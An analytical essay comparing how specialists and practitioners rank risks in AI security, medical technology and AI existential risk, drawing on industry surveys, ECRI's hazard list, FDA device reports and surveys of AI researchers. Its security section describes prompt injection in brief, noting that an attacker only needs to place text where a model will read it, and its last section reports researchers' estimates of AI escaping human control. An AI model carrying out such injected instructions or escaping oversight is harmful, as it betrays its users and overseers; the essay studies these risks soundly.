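For its *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), the consulting firm PwC collected answers from 3,934 executives across 71 countries, some running businesses and others running technology. The survey was open from May to July 2026. PwC asked the security leaders among them which threats their organisations were least prepared for. Attacks on AI systems came first at 50 per cent, followed by threats to cloud services (40), breaches at companies they depend on (34) and ransomware (33).

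A company can be poorly prepared for a threat it has little reason to fear. In the previous year's edition, PwC's *New world, new rules*, quantum computing ranked fourth among the threats that security leaders felt least ready for, at 26 per cent, but only 8 per cent put quantum readiness among their top three budget priorities. Many of the leaders presumably thought the danger was years away.

The previous edition also shows how much the survey's format affects its results. Its chart listed twelve threats, and attacks on AI systems were not among them, so they could not have come first. Respondents chose three threats in that edition. In 2026 they chose five, according to *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (Markovic, 2026). If the list stayed about as long, that change alone would raise the average percentage choosing each threat by two thirds.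 Ransomware rose from 20 to 33 per cent, an increase of almost exactly two thirds, so the rise is poor evidence that companies have become less prepared for it.

PwC asked separately about attacks that use AI. Compromise by autonomous botnets (networks of hijacked computers) came first at 53 per cent, with adversarial attacks and data poisoning both at 52. In *AI Threats Top Cybersecurity Preparedness Gap, PwC Finds*, Muncaster (2026) wrote that 52 per cent of respondents called adversarial AI attacks the biggest gap in their preparations. This seems to merge the two questions, and it reports a top-five choice as a first choice. Readers who see only the press coverage could easily conclude that most security leaders fear adversarial attacks above everything else.

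### Seniority and sponsors

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) compares the answers of chief executives with those of the security chiefs who report to them or their deputies. The survey included 105 chief executives and 316 security chiefs, according to Computer Weekly. The chief executives ranked fraud and phishing first and AI vulnerabilities second. The security chiefs ranked ransomware first and supply chain disruption second, as they had the year before. Asked about generative AI, 30 per cent of chief executives named data leaks as the most significant concern and 28 per cent named attackers' growing capabilities, a difference of about two people.

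The Forum describes the contrast as one between the boardroom and the front line, whereas SANS counts security chiefs as leaders and compares them with security practitioners. When SANS asked both groups an identically worded question, 50 per cent of leaders and 36 per cent of practitioners said that their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risk. Bromiley calls this a real difference in perception. But there were only 57 leaders, so the 14-point gap is barely large enough to rule out chance, and nothing suggests that the practitioners worked for those leaders. Companies with formal programmes may have been more common in one group.

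People's jobs, as well as their seniority, affect which risks they worry about. In a survey by NetFoundry (2026), which sells secure networking software, 60 per cent of chief technology officers worried about flaws in AI infrastructure, but only 41 per cent of security chiefs did. The company says this is because people who build the infrastructure see the risk up close.

NetFoundry would also benefit if more people worried about infrastructure, and most of these surveys have a similar conflict of interest. Two of Bitdefender's top three AI threats involve getting past the kind of protection it sells. PwC, which advises companies on security, says outsourced security services have become essential. Backslash Security's *2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026) says the company sponsored SANS because the findings match what it sees among customers, then offers a product that finds AI agents on company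 computers. O'Reilly sells training, and Loukides writes about skills gaps.

None of this shows that anybody altered the answers. A sponsor has more influence over which questions are asked and which results reach the headline than over how people respond. Findings that recur under sponsors with different products therefore deserve more trust. One is the fear of leaks, which came first or a close second in the O'Reilly, Bitdefender and Darktrace surveys and among the Forum's chief executives.

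### What specialists put first

AI security specialists mostly show their priorities in what they publish, and much of what they published in 2025 and 2026 concerned prompt injection and agents. Like OWASP, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised developers in December 2025 to limit the damage a successful prompt injection can do. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* from the same month calls for ongoing risk management instead of a one-off patch.

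*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro, counts 2,130 publicly listed AI-related vulnerabilities in 2025, about a third more than in 2024. Nearly half of those with a severity score were rated high or critical, particularly in agents and in MCP servers, which connect models to outside tools and data. The research firm Gartner combines the two concerns in a forecast that appears in Palo Alto Networks' *Emerging Tech Impact Radar*. Gartner expects that through 2029 more than half of successful attacks on AI agents will use prompt injection to exploit weak access controls.

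The attack that specialists rank first is far down the list for O'Reilly's respondents, but the disagreement shrinks when staff are asked specifically about agents. When O'Reilly asked such a question, the top worry was agents with excessive permissions or no obvious owner, which is very close to Gartner's access control problem.

Zeltser (2026) describes a similar result in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report*. Zeltser and Sounil Yu, both security specialists, asked over 300 security professionals which parts of their AI systems worried them most. The most common answers were the credentials that agents act with and "runtime AI data", meaning the prompts, retrieved documents and memory that flow through an agent. A malicious instruction has to travel through that data to reach the model, so some of these respondents may have been worrying about prompt injection without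 using the term.

Security teams still deal with problems of training and supervision far more than people who study how models fail. An employee might paste a confidential contract into a chatbot, or a manager might forward an AI summary without reading it. Neither mistake requires an attacker, and a researcher would learn little new by studying them. Specialists also look further ahead. Gartner's forecast runs to 2029, while security teams have to handle immediate problems.

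### Early studies of attacks on machine learning

The two groups were further apart before chatbots. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning systems. Twenty-five of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to protect those systems. They worried most about data poisoning, whereas academic research at the time concentrated on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model misread them. One security analyst named targeted phishing and ordinary malware as the main threats, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

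Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, compared the six attacks that researchers had studied most with how 271 practitioners used AI. All six could apply to some real systems, but researchers often assumed too capable an attacker, such as one with information about the model or its training data that outsiders seldom have. Practitioners who dismissed the research had a good argument on this point.

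Prompt injection has weakened this argument, and few security analysts would now call the subject futuristic. An attacker doesn't need access to the model or its training data, only a way to put text where the model will read it, such as a résumé or support ticket. In the SANS survey, 42 per cent of respondents had seen or suffered attacks on AI models. Snyk's *The Secure Path to AI-Powered Development* cites another O'Reilly report in which 33 per cent of developers said that prompt injection had already targeted them. Both figures depend on people recognising an attack and labelling it correctly.

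### What breach records show

The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, the latest yearly study by the US telecoms company Verizon, found that 48 per cent of breaches involved ransomware. This supports the security chiefs' answer in the World Economic Forum's survey fairly well. The report is a less fair test of the chief executives' answer, because a fraudster who talks a company into paying a false invoice may never break into its systems.

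The record supports the staff view of how often leaks happen through AI tools. According to the National Law Review's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026), Verizon found that 67 per cent of people who used AI services on company devices did so through non-corporate accounts. Shadow AI had become the third most common non-malicious insider action that monitoring detected, and its share had grown fourfold in a year. Kiteworks reports that Verizon's data included 858,440 AI-related alerts from data-loss-prevention software, which monitors for confidential material leaving a company.

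An alert does not mean that harm has occurred. If an employee pastes source code into a chatbot, the company has lost control of the code, but a competitor may never see it. Most AI providers promise business customers that they will not train models on what users submit. Loukides doubts that companies can rely on such promises, but the alerts cannot confirm this judgement about what providers might do.

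There is less evidence to support the fear of self-mutating malware. For the same report, Verizon worked with the AI company Anthropic to study 793 attackers (Security Boulevard, *The AI Governance Gap*, 2026). The median attacker had used AI for, or asked it about, 15 known techniques. Verizon concluded that AI's main effect was "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2026). This conclusion may already be out of date because, as Verizon (2026) notes, the data come from 2025, before the latest advances in frontier models.

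Cost figures support the specialists' ranking. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*, IBM's yearly study covered 602 breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, and 21 per cent were related to AI, up from 13 per cent. IBM reports that the most expensive attacks on companies' AI systems were model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, at an average of $6.07 million, and prompt injection, at $5.89 million. The study included only about 126 AI-related breaches of all types, so each average is probably based on a few dozen cases at most.

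IBM also found that 92 per cent of the organisations with AI-related breaches lacked proper access controls for AI. This fits the specialists' emphasis on permissions, but the figure is hard to interpret without the equivalent for organisations that had no breach. If 90 per cent of those also lacked the controls, the 92 per cent would be almost no evidence that missing controls cause breaches.

Staff may therefore be right about which hazard is most common, and specialists about which is worst when it happens. Which hazard should rank first depends on figures that neither source supplies. If a company has a 1 per cent chance each year of a prompt injection breach at IBM's average cost, its expected loss from such breaches is $58,900 a year. If its employees also paste confidential material into chatbots 500 times a year, those leaks would have to cost about $118 each, on average, to equal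 that loss. Most would cost nothing, but one leaked merger plan could cost more than all the others combined.

### What security teams can see

The best argument for the staff view is that security teams see their own logs, and very little of that information reaches a public database. Ignorance alone doesn't explain their worries. TechRound reports that in a survey by the security company Heimdal, the teams with the clearest view of their AI use were the most concerned about it. But worried teams may have looked harder, so we can't conclude from the survey that seeing more made them worry.

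Many teams have also experienced leaks. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Too* (Coker, 2026) reports that 47 per cent of security leaders had experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools. The survey came from BlackFog, which sells controls for that problem and presents the survey on its own site (McCague, 2026, *47% of security leaders have experienced sensitive data exposure through AI tools*). The exact percentage deserves some caution, but leaks would still be more than a minor concern unless the figure were far too high.

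One weakness of the staff view is that security teams see only what they log. In the SANS survey, 63 per cent of practitioners said they lacked visibility into where their organisation used AI models and what those models exposed. An employee who uses a personal account on a personal phone leaves nothing in the company's records. A prompt injection may leave no obvious trace either, so the 11 per cent may reflect both how rarely prompt injection does harm and how rarely security teams recognise it.

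Lakera's *2025 GenAI Security Readiness Report* (2025) hints at this. Fifteen per cent of respondents said their organisations had reported an incident involving generative AI, and prompt injection, data leaks and biased output were among the most common types. Lakera sells protection against prompt injection and may have attracted respondents who already look for it, but companies that look for prompt injection are also more likely to find it.

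Uneven detection can distort a team's impression of how common each risk is. Suppose employees paste confidential material into chatbots 200 times a year and monitoring software catches half of these cases. Over the same year, attackers succeed with 20 prompt injections, and the team finds one in its logs. The team sees 100 leaks for every injection, when the true ratio is ten to one. It would be right to think leaks are more common, but would greatly underestimate how often attackers succeed.

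A team can measure this distortion by planting fake confidential files and harmless injected instructions, then counting how many of each its monitoring detects. If the monitoring detects 50 per cent of the planted leaks and 5 per cent of the planted injections, the team can use those rates to correct the counts in its logs. Few teams can do this. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence* reports that 71 per cent of the security chiefs surveyed had not tested their AI systems at all.

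## Medicine: ECRI's hazard list, clinicians' surveys and adverse event reports

Companies can keep most of their AI security failures private, but US law requires makers of medical devices to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a product may have killed or seriously injured someone. Even with this duty to report, specialists' concerns, clinicians' concerns and the recorded harms from AI in medicine do not match well. The duty also does not cover the hazard that specialists rank first.

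Those specialists work at ECRI, an American non-profit organisation that tests medical devices and investigates accidents involving them. Each year it lists the technology hazards that most need attention. The latest edition, *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards for 2026* (2026), ranks the misuse of AI chatbots first, ahead of a sudden loss of computer systems and of substandard or counterfeit medical products.

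### How ECRI chooses its ten hazards

ECRI defines a hazard as any fault, design feature or way of using a device or system that might put patients or users at risk. Its engineers, scientists, clinicians and safety analysts nominate topics, drawing on accident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, published research, thousands of problem reports from hospitals, and conversations with clinicians, purchasing staff and suppliers. Other ECRI staff and outside advisers then review the nominations and select ten. Practitioners therefore influence the list mostly by supplying information.

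The selectors weigh severity, frequency, breadth (how many places or people the hazard could affect), insidiousness (how hard it is to spot), public profile and preventability. Every hazard on the list must be preventable to some degree, and any one of the other criteria can be enough to include it. ECRI ranks the hazards it thinks deserve attention now, which it says are "not necessarily the most frequently reported problems" or the ones with the worst consequences.

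ECRI's criteria include public profile, which covers whether a hazard is likely to attract publicity and whether regulators have taken it up. Psychologists usually treat salience as a source of bias in risk judgements, but ECRI deliberately counts a form of it. That is reasonable because ECRI advises hospitals, and bad publicity can hurt them too. But chatbots are constantly in the news, so their rank may partly reflect how much people talk about them.

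Preventability may also count in favour of listing chatbots as a hazard. One of ECRI's tests is whether raising awareness of a hazard would reduce it. Publishing a list raises awareness, so hazards caused by people misunderstanding a tool are good candidates.

AI also topped the list in 2025, but for a different hazard. ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* describes the hazard as "risks with AI-enabled health technologies", which suggests products made for medicine. The 2026 entry concerns general chatbots available to anyone. The older hazard has not necessarily shrunk, because ECRI warns readers not to assume that a topic it drops no longer matters. AI in diagnosis leads ECRI's separate list of patient safety concerns for 2026, which also covers matters such as rural care and staff shortages.

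### The evidence behind first place

ECRI's best-known example comes from its own testing. In many operations, surgeons cut tissue with an electric current, which leaves the body safely through a pad on the patient's skin called a return electrode. ECRI asked a chatbot whether the pad could go over the shoulder blade, and the chatbot said yes. According to ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards*, following this advice would have put the patient at risk of burns. The pad makes poor contact with skin over bone, so the current concentrates in a small area.

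ECRI's experts say that chatbots have suggested wrong diagnoses, recommended unnecessary tests and invented body parts. ECRI tested only general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Betsy Lehman Center, a Massachusetts state agency, explains in *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* that ECRI deliberately left out health products such as ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence, a service for doctors that draws on medical journals. The results therefore provide little evidence about doctors' use of specialised tools.

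ECRI's public summaries give striking examples but not the number of questions its testers asked, so readers can't work out the error rate. One dangerous answer in 20 would be a very different finding from one in 20,000. The rate of harm would also depend on whether the person asking noticed the error. An experienced theatre nurse who asked about the shoulder blade would probably notice that the answer was wrong. A new member of staff in a hurry might not, and a patient at home usually has nobody to check with.

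### What doctors and nurses put first

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US doctors in January and February 2026. None of the published questions asked them to rank the hazards of AI, and the top concern varied with the question. Of ten aspects of medicine, privacy was the only one that more doctors expected AI to harm than to help. Of seven regulatory actions that might increase their trust, clear rules on liability ranked first. Among conditions for adopting AI, the most doctors (88 per cent) called independent checks of safety and efficacy important, compared with 86 per cent for assurances about privacy. Seventy per cent were somewhat or very concerned that medical students and junior doctors would lose skills. Figures from the survey could therefore be cited to present privacy, liability, safety or skills as doctors'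 chief worry.

Other surveys come closer to a ranking. In June 2025 the Royal College of Physicians, a British professional body, emailed 18,808 doctors, and 541 of them, about 3 per cent, answered its question about concerns. The College calls the risk of error their "biggest concern", but the percentages add up to about 400, so the average doctor must have ticked about four answers. For its report *How are GPs using AI?*, the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, worked with the Royal College of General Practitioners to survey 2,108 British family doctors (GPs) in the same year.

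The staffing firm AMN Healthcare and the consulting firm McKinsey both surveyed American nurses. In AMN's *Survey of Registered Nurses 2025* (2025), nurses familiar with AI chose their top three concerns. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports answers from more than 500 nurses in 2026. McKinsey ranks privacy third at 16 per cent but another concern sixth at 22 per cent, so it must have mixed two measures, and only the order of its concerns is safe to use.

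| Survey | Who answered | Leading concerns about AI, in order |
|---|---|---|
| Royal College of Physicians | UK physicians | Error (73%), liability (54%), loss of skill (52%) |
| Nuffield Trust | UK GPs who do not use AI | Liability (89%), lack of regulation (88%), clinical errors (83%), privacy (82%) |
| AMN Healthcare | US nurses familiar with AI | Patient safety (45%), weaker connection with patients (40%), lack of empathy (36%), privacy (33%) |
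| McKinsey | US nurses | Accuracy of outputs, lack of human interaction, privacy |

Physicians ranked error well above liability, while GPs ranked liability above error. The College's low response rate could explain some of this difference, because doctors who answer a questionnaire about AI may not be typical. Among GPs, liability's one-point lead over lack of regulation is too small to be meaningful, but its six-point lead over clinical errors is harder to dismiss.

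A GP who ranks liability first and an ECRI analyst who ranks wrong answers first might have the same event in mind, since a doctor is rarely sued over an AI tool that worked. GPs who say they fear liability may well be thinking of a wrong output that they failed to catch and would have to answer for. ECRI ranks dangers to patients and users of technology, so a doctor's legal exposure could hardly appear on its list.

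The nurses' answers fit this reading. In the AMN survey, nurses ranked patient safety first and regulatory and legal challenges ninth. Nurses seldom choose which AI tool a hospital buys or sign off the diagnosis it supports, so they probably expect doctors and managers to take most of the blame. They also rank the loss of human contact, a harm that the doctors' surveys barely cover and that no device database would record.

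### Overreliance and loss of skill

The surveys match ECRI's concerns most closely on overreliance. The Betsy Lehman Center reports that Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's chief executive, describes the danger of chatbots as people relying on them "without question". Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer Health survey examines AI use and concerns among clinicians, patients* reports that 74 per cent of clinicians were concerned in 2026 about "deskilling", which the survey defined as relying on AI so heavily that people lose skills and stop noticing its mistakes. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical information tools, so it has an interest in doctors wanting sources they can trust.

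Doctors worry more about other people losing skills to AI than about losing their own. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70 per cent were somewhat or very concerned about students and junior doctors, but only 28 per cent about themselves. Some of that gap is reasonable, since a trainee who lets AI write every summary may never learn to write one. Still, only 35 per cent of doctors in their first ten years of practice were concerned about their own skills. Sjöberg found a similar pattern among experts, who saw less danger in the risks they managed themselves.

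People who use AI also worry less about it. Among the GPs, 83 per cent of non-users were concerned about clinical errors, compared with about 70 per cent of users. *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, on the website Nurse.org, reports that 53 per cent of nurses who use AI trust it for patient care, against 12 per cent of those who do not. Experience may have reassured the users, but people who already trusted AI were also more likely to try it. But working with AI does not always reassure people. Advisory Board (2024) describes a union survey from the same year in which 69 per cent of nurses whose employers used algorithms to score patients' needs said their own assessments differed from the algorithms' scores, though the survey could not show which were right.

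### Whether ECRI and the clinicians answered the same question

ECRI compared misuse of chatbots with computer outages, counterfeit drugs and dirty instruments, whereas the clinicians surveyed only compared worries about AI with each other. A doctor could agree with ECRI's report and still put liability first in a survey about AI, or could consider AI a hospital's smallest problem and still tick "error". None of these surveys shows where clinicians would rank chatbots among all the technology hazards they face.

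The surveys also dealt mostly with AI in clinical practice, whereas ECRI's hazard includes patients asking a chatbot at home. In the American Medical Association's survey, 70 per cent of doctors thought patients' use of general chatbots for health information was positive or made no difference. The disagreement with ECRI is smaller than this figure suggests, because the Association adds that doctors find such use acceptable within limits, and ECRI agrees that chatbots can provide valuable help.

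There may be a disagreement about where the limits on patients' use of AI should lie. Doctors were most comfortable with patients asking about medicines and side effects, which 68 per cent sometimes or definitely wanted them to do. They were least comfortable with patients using AI to interpret pathology results, which 49 per cent would rarely or never want. Yet a doctor normally reads the pathology result too, and can correct a chatbot's mistake at the next appointment. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe together, that person may take them the same evening. The questions doctors welcome most could therefore be the more dangerous ones, because there is less chance to catch an error before it does harm. But chatbots may answer routine questions about medicines far more accurately than they read pathology reports. Testers could settle this by putting several hundred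 questions of each type to the same chatbots and having specialists grade the answers for potential harm.

Some doctors are among the users ECRI has in mind. In the Royal College of Physicians survey, 69 per cent of the 305 doctors who answered a question about personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot used it for clinical questions. That is about 210 people, more than a third of the roughly 570 who answered the survey's other questions on AI use. Error was the top concern in the same survey, so many doctors evidently use these tools despite worries about wrong answers.

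### What US device reports contain

The FDA collects reports of medical device problems in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths and serious injuries, while reporting is voluntary for doctors, nurses and patients. Anyone can search the published reports, but the FDA warns against calculating rates from them, because nobody knows how many problems go unreported or how often people use each device. A report also does not prove that the device caused the harm.

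*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) examines 266 MAUDE reports, from 2015 to October 2021, about devices that use machine learning. Of these, 16 per cent described harm and another 66 per cent described a hazard that could have led to harm. In 82 per cent, the problem was in the device's input data, such as a poor image. Device faults accounted for 93 per cent of the reports and mistakes in using the device for 7 per cent, but the mistakes in use were about four times as likely to harm someone.

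Device faults caused more harm in total, but a single mistake in use was more dangerous, so the ranking depends on which one counts. Mistakes in use made up about 19 of the 266 reports. If they were four times as likely as device faults to cause harm, they would account for roughly ten of the 43 or so harmful events. ECRI's top hazard for 2026 is a form of misuse, the smallest category by number of reports.

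Many reports contain too little information to be useful. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on devices that contain AI. They judged that AI might have contributed to the problem in 108 reports (25 per cent) and could not tell in another 148 (34.5 per cent). The true share could therefore be anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent, depending on how many of the unclear cases AI contributed to. By comparison, OWASP's classifiers failed to sort 14 per cent of their security records.

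Vague reports are to be expected, because a nurse who sees a monitor miss a dangerous heart rhythm can describe what happened but may not know that the monitor contains AI, or whether the AI or a loose sensor was to blame. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, examined the reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the present system is inadequate for judging their safety. An AI tool may also become less accurate because its hospital starts to treat different patients, without any single event standing out as a malfunction. A database of separate events is badly suited to showing this kind of drift, which 48 per cent of the British physicians named as a concern.

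### Harm that the device record misses

The FDA does not regulate general chatbots as medical devices, so the device rules do not require chatbot makers or hospitals to report harm the chatbots cause. Someone could still mention a chatbot in a voluntary report, but MAUDE would contain few such cases however many occurred. We can therefore learn almost nothing from its low count about whether ECRI is right.

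The electrode example shows how a case could be reported without any mention of the chatbot. If a member of staff followed the chatbot's advice and the patient was burned, the hospital would probably file a report about the electrode or the surgical generator, since those devices touched the patient. An analyst would count the case as an electrical burn unless the staff member admitted to asking a chatbot and whoever wrote the report chose to include it. Similarly, a security incident that began as a prompt injection can be recorded as a data leak.

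Staff may have reasons to leave that detail out. Asking a consumer chatbot how to position surgical equipment may break hospital rules, and admitting it is embarrassing. ECRI's chief medical officer said in a release, quoted by the trade magazine 24x7, that people can overlook early signs of danger "when frontline clinicians do not feel psychologically safe reporting concerns". ECRI ranks poor recognition and reporting of harm fifth among its patient safety concerns for 2026, and a culture of blame eighth. The HHS inspector general found that hospitals failed to capture half of known harm events, which suggests that the concern about reporting is well founded even for harms that don't involve AI.

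In August 2026 ECRI said that no central body in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong outputs or how often those outputs reach patients. It extended its problem reporting network, which dates from 1972, to cover AI errors and near misses. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety or risk, who may see fewer AI errors than ward staff do. In the past year, 31 per cent had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34 per cent had not and 35 per cent were unsure. Nine per cent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

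Eleven people are too few for a reliable rate. The "unsure" answers are perhaps more informative, because over a third of a group whose job includes looking for safety problems could not say whether they had met one of these. The survey covered AI tools of all sorts, and respondents had met AI scribes, which write up notes from a recorded consultation, more often than chatbots (37 per cent against 31). So even this survey does not show that chatbots cause more trouble than other AI tools in hospitals.

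### Whether a hazard with little reported harm can rank first

Tubing misconnections, fifth on ECRI's list, are a useful comparison with chatbots because their harm is well documented. Many medical tubes share the same connector, so a nurse can attach a feeding tube to a line that runs into a vein. ECRI's *Examining the Greatest Health Technology Threats of 2026* notes that patients have died this way. For chatbots, the article reports only the results of ECRI's tests. The table compares the two hazards on ECRI's criteria. Its entries are inferred from ECRI's public descriptions and other evidence, and are not ECRI's own scores.

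| Criterion | Misuse of AI chatbots (1st) | Tubing misconnections (5th) |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Tests produced advice that could injure someone | Patients have died |
| Frequency | Unknown | Known to happen, with reported cases |
| Breadth | Patients, clinicians and other staff everywhere | Places that still use the shared connector |
| Insidiousness | Wrong answers sound authoritative | The wrong tube fits |
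| Public profile | Very high | Low outside hospitals |
| Preventability | Caution, training, checking answers | Connectors that fit only the correct line |

Breadth is where chatbots have the clearest advantage. OpenAI says that more than 40 million people a day turn to ChatGPT for health information. The number who come to harm depends on what happens next:

people harmed per day = people who ask × share given a seriously wrong answer × share of those who act on it × share of those who suffer serious harm

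If each of the three shares is 1 per cent, the result is 40 people a day, or about 14,600 a year, which would justify a very high rank. If each is 0.3 per cent, the result is about one a day, or 400 a year. If each is 3 per cent, it is about 1,080 a day, or nearly 400,000 a year. These shares are invented, but nobody has good figures for the real ones, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The highest estimate is about a thousand times the lowest, yet MAUDE could look much the same in every case.

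With uncertainty this large, a high rank is defensible even before anyone has counted the harm. The record can't capture that harm, so waiting for a count would mean waiting indefinitely. ECRI also asks which hazards deserve attention in the coming year, and people form habits with a new tool early, so a warning may do more good now than in five years.

The same uncertainty makes it hard to defend ranking chatbots first. If the true figure were near the bottom of that range, several hazards lower on the list might well do more harm. The calculation also leaves out the people whom chatbots help, for example by persuading someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. ECRI expects rising costs and clinic closures to push more patients towards chatbots, and some of them would otherwise get no advice. Those benefits are a reason not to ban chatbots, but preventing avoidable mistakes remains just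 as worthwhile.

ECRI's order is even harder to justify on preventability. ECRI's own report says that removing a hazard through engineering is always better than training that can only warn of it. Safer connectors for feeding tubes and epidurals already exist and are widely used in many countries, but American hospitals have been slow to switch. For chatbots, ECRI recommends that users learn the limits and verify the answers, and that hospitals train staff, set up committees and audit their tools. Schabacker himself doubts how much a nominal human check achieves. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reports his point that a hospital can't learn from a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray how many of the AI's serious errors reviewers catch.

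A hospital that can fund only one project this year could therefore reasonably replace its connectors before it addresses chatbots, even if chatbots do more harm to the public as a whole. The hospital controls its connectors completely but has little say over what patients type into chatbots at home. A health ministry or a chatbot company could reasonably choose the opposite order. ECRI writes one list for hospitals, manufacturers and policymakers, and no single order can suit all of them.

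Better data on AI devices may be coming. Schabacker said in November 2026 that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI devices in everyday use, and that its reporting network had begun to receive AI reports, according to Health Data Management. But the contract concerns AI-enabled devices, so it may well not cover general chatbots. The network can take reports about any AI tool used in patient care, but it will receive few about patients who asked a chatbot at home, were falsely reassured and never contacted a hospital.

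Emergency departments could fill part of that gap by asking a random sample of patients whether they had consulted a chatbot before coming, and what it had advised. Doctors could then compare the advice with the final diagnosis. If 200 of 2,000 patients had consulted a chatbot, and it had wrongly told 10 of them to wait and rightly told 60 to come at once, researchers would have a first estimate of the harm and the benefit. This sample would miss anyone who stayed at home, so researchers would also need to survey the general public.

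## AI safety: machine learning researchers and AI safety specialists

AI safety specialists are best known for warning that advanced AI could escape human control and kill everyone, or permanently take away humanity's power over its own future. They call this an existential risk. The practitioners in this comparison are machine learning researchers, who develop AI systems or study how to improve them. Many work at universities rather than on commercial products. Researchers could in principle count the people whom chatbots harm, but an existential catastrophe has never happened, so there are no incidents to count. The evidence is therefore mostly surveys, and the answers depend heavily on the question.

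### Two large surveys of machine learning researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to every author whose address they could find, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and paid $50 for an answer. Fifteen per cent responded. The median researcher put the chance of AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 5 per cent.

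In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London analysed 4,260 responses from the summer of 2024. They had first published some of these in *Visions, values, voices* (2025). They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into 51 categories. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the impact on jobs (7.1). Existential risk came sixteenth, at 3.4 per cent.

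Most of the people approached for both surveys did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey, but the responses they analysed came from 4.3 per cent. Grace and colleagues did more to find out whom they had missed, by looking up a sample of non-respondents. Researchers in industry were only 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Their underrepresentation matters for a comparison with practitioners, although the median for the extinction questions was 5 per cent in both industry and academia.

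Critics of the 2023 survey have mostly objected to who took part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, an ethics researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspects that people keen to have their voices heard were more likely to reply. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people inflated the result. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, and they are unlikely to have taken part because of a longstanding fear of AI.

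The figure is now three years old. The research group AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025. The paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) still uses the 2023 answers as its benchmark for what AI researchers think.

### A probability and a top worry

*Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a commentary by Karanam, a member of the London team, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not". The survey can't show that, because respondents gave only their greatest worry. If 100 researchers all thought AI had a 5 per cent chance of causing extinction but were certain it would spread misinformation, they might all name misinformation, and existential risk would score zero. The 5 per cent in the 2023 survey is a probability and the 3.4 per cent in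 the later one is a share of respondents, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

Grace and colleagues asked a single pool of researchers for probabilities and also asked how much concern each of 11 scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The table shows these results beside those of O'Donovan and colleagues.

| Question | People who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is AI to cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 1,321 | Median 5% |
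| How likely is this within the next 100 years? | 655 | Median 5% |
| How likely is this because humans cannot control AI? | 661 | Median 10% |
| How much concern does each of 11 scenarios deserve? | 1,345 | False information first; a catastrophe caused by AI with badly set goals seventh |
| What one thing most worries you about AI? (London survey) | 3,718 | Malicious use first; existential risk sixteenth |

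The low rank of existential risk in the London survey is also partly due to how answers were categorised. "Alignment and control" (4.0 per cent), "advanced AI" (2.0), "safety" (1.6) and "disempowerment" (1.0) were all separate from existential risk. If no answer had more than one of these labels, combining all five categories would raise the headline figure from 3 per cent to as much as 12 per cent, above malicious use. But a coder who merged these could also merge malicious use with misuse, overuse and uncritical use, which O'Donovan and colleagues found in nearly a quarter of answers. Worries about what people do with AI would then rank higher again.

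A researcher can expect AI to go well and still think the chance of disaster is uncomfortably high. In the London survey, 87 per cent thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the 2023 survey, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

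The probabilities also contradict each other. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. But the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual need have been inconsistent, but the two medians can't both be right. The forecasts of dates have a similar problem. Grace and colleagues asked one group when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another when machines would be able to do every job. The combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for jobs.

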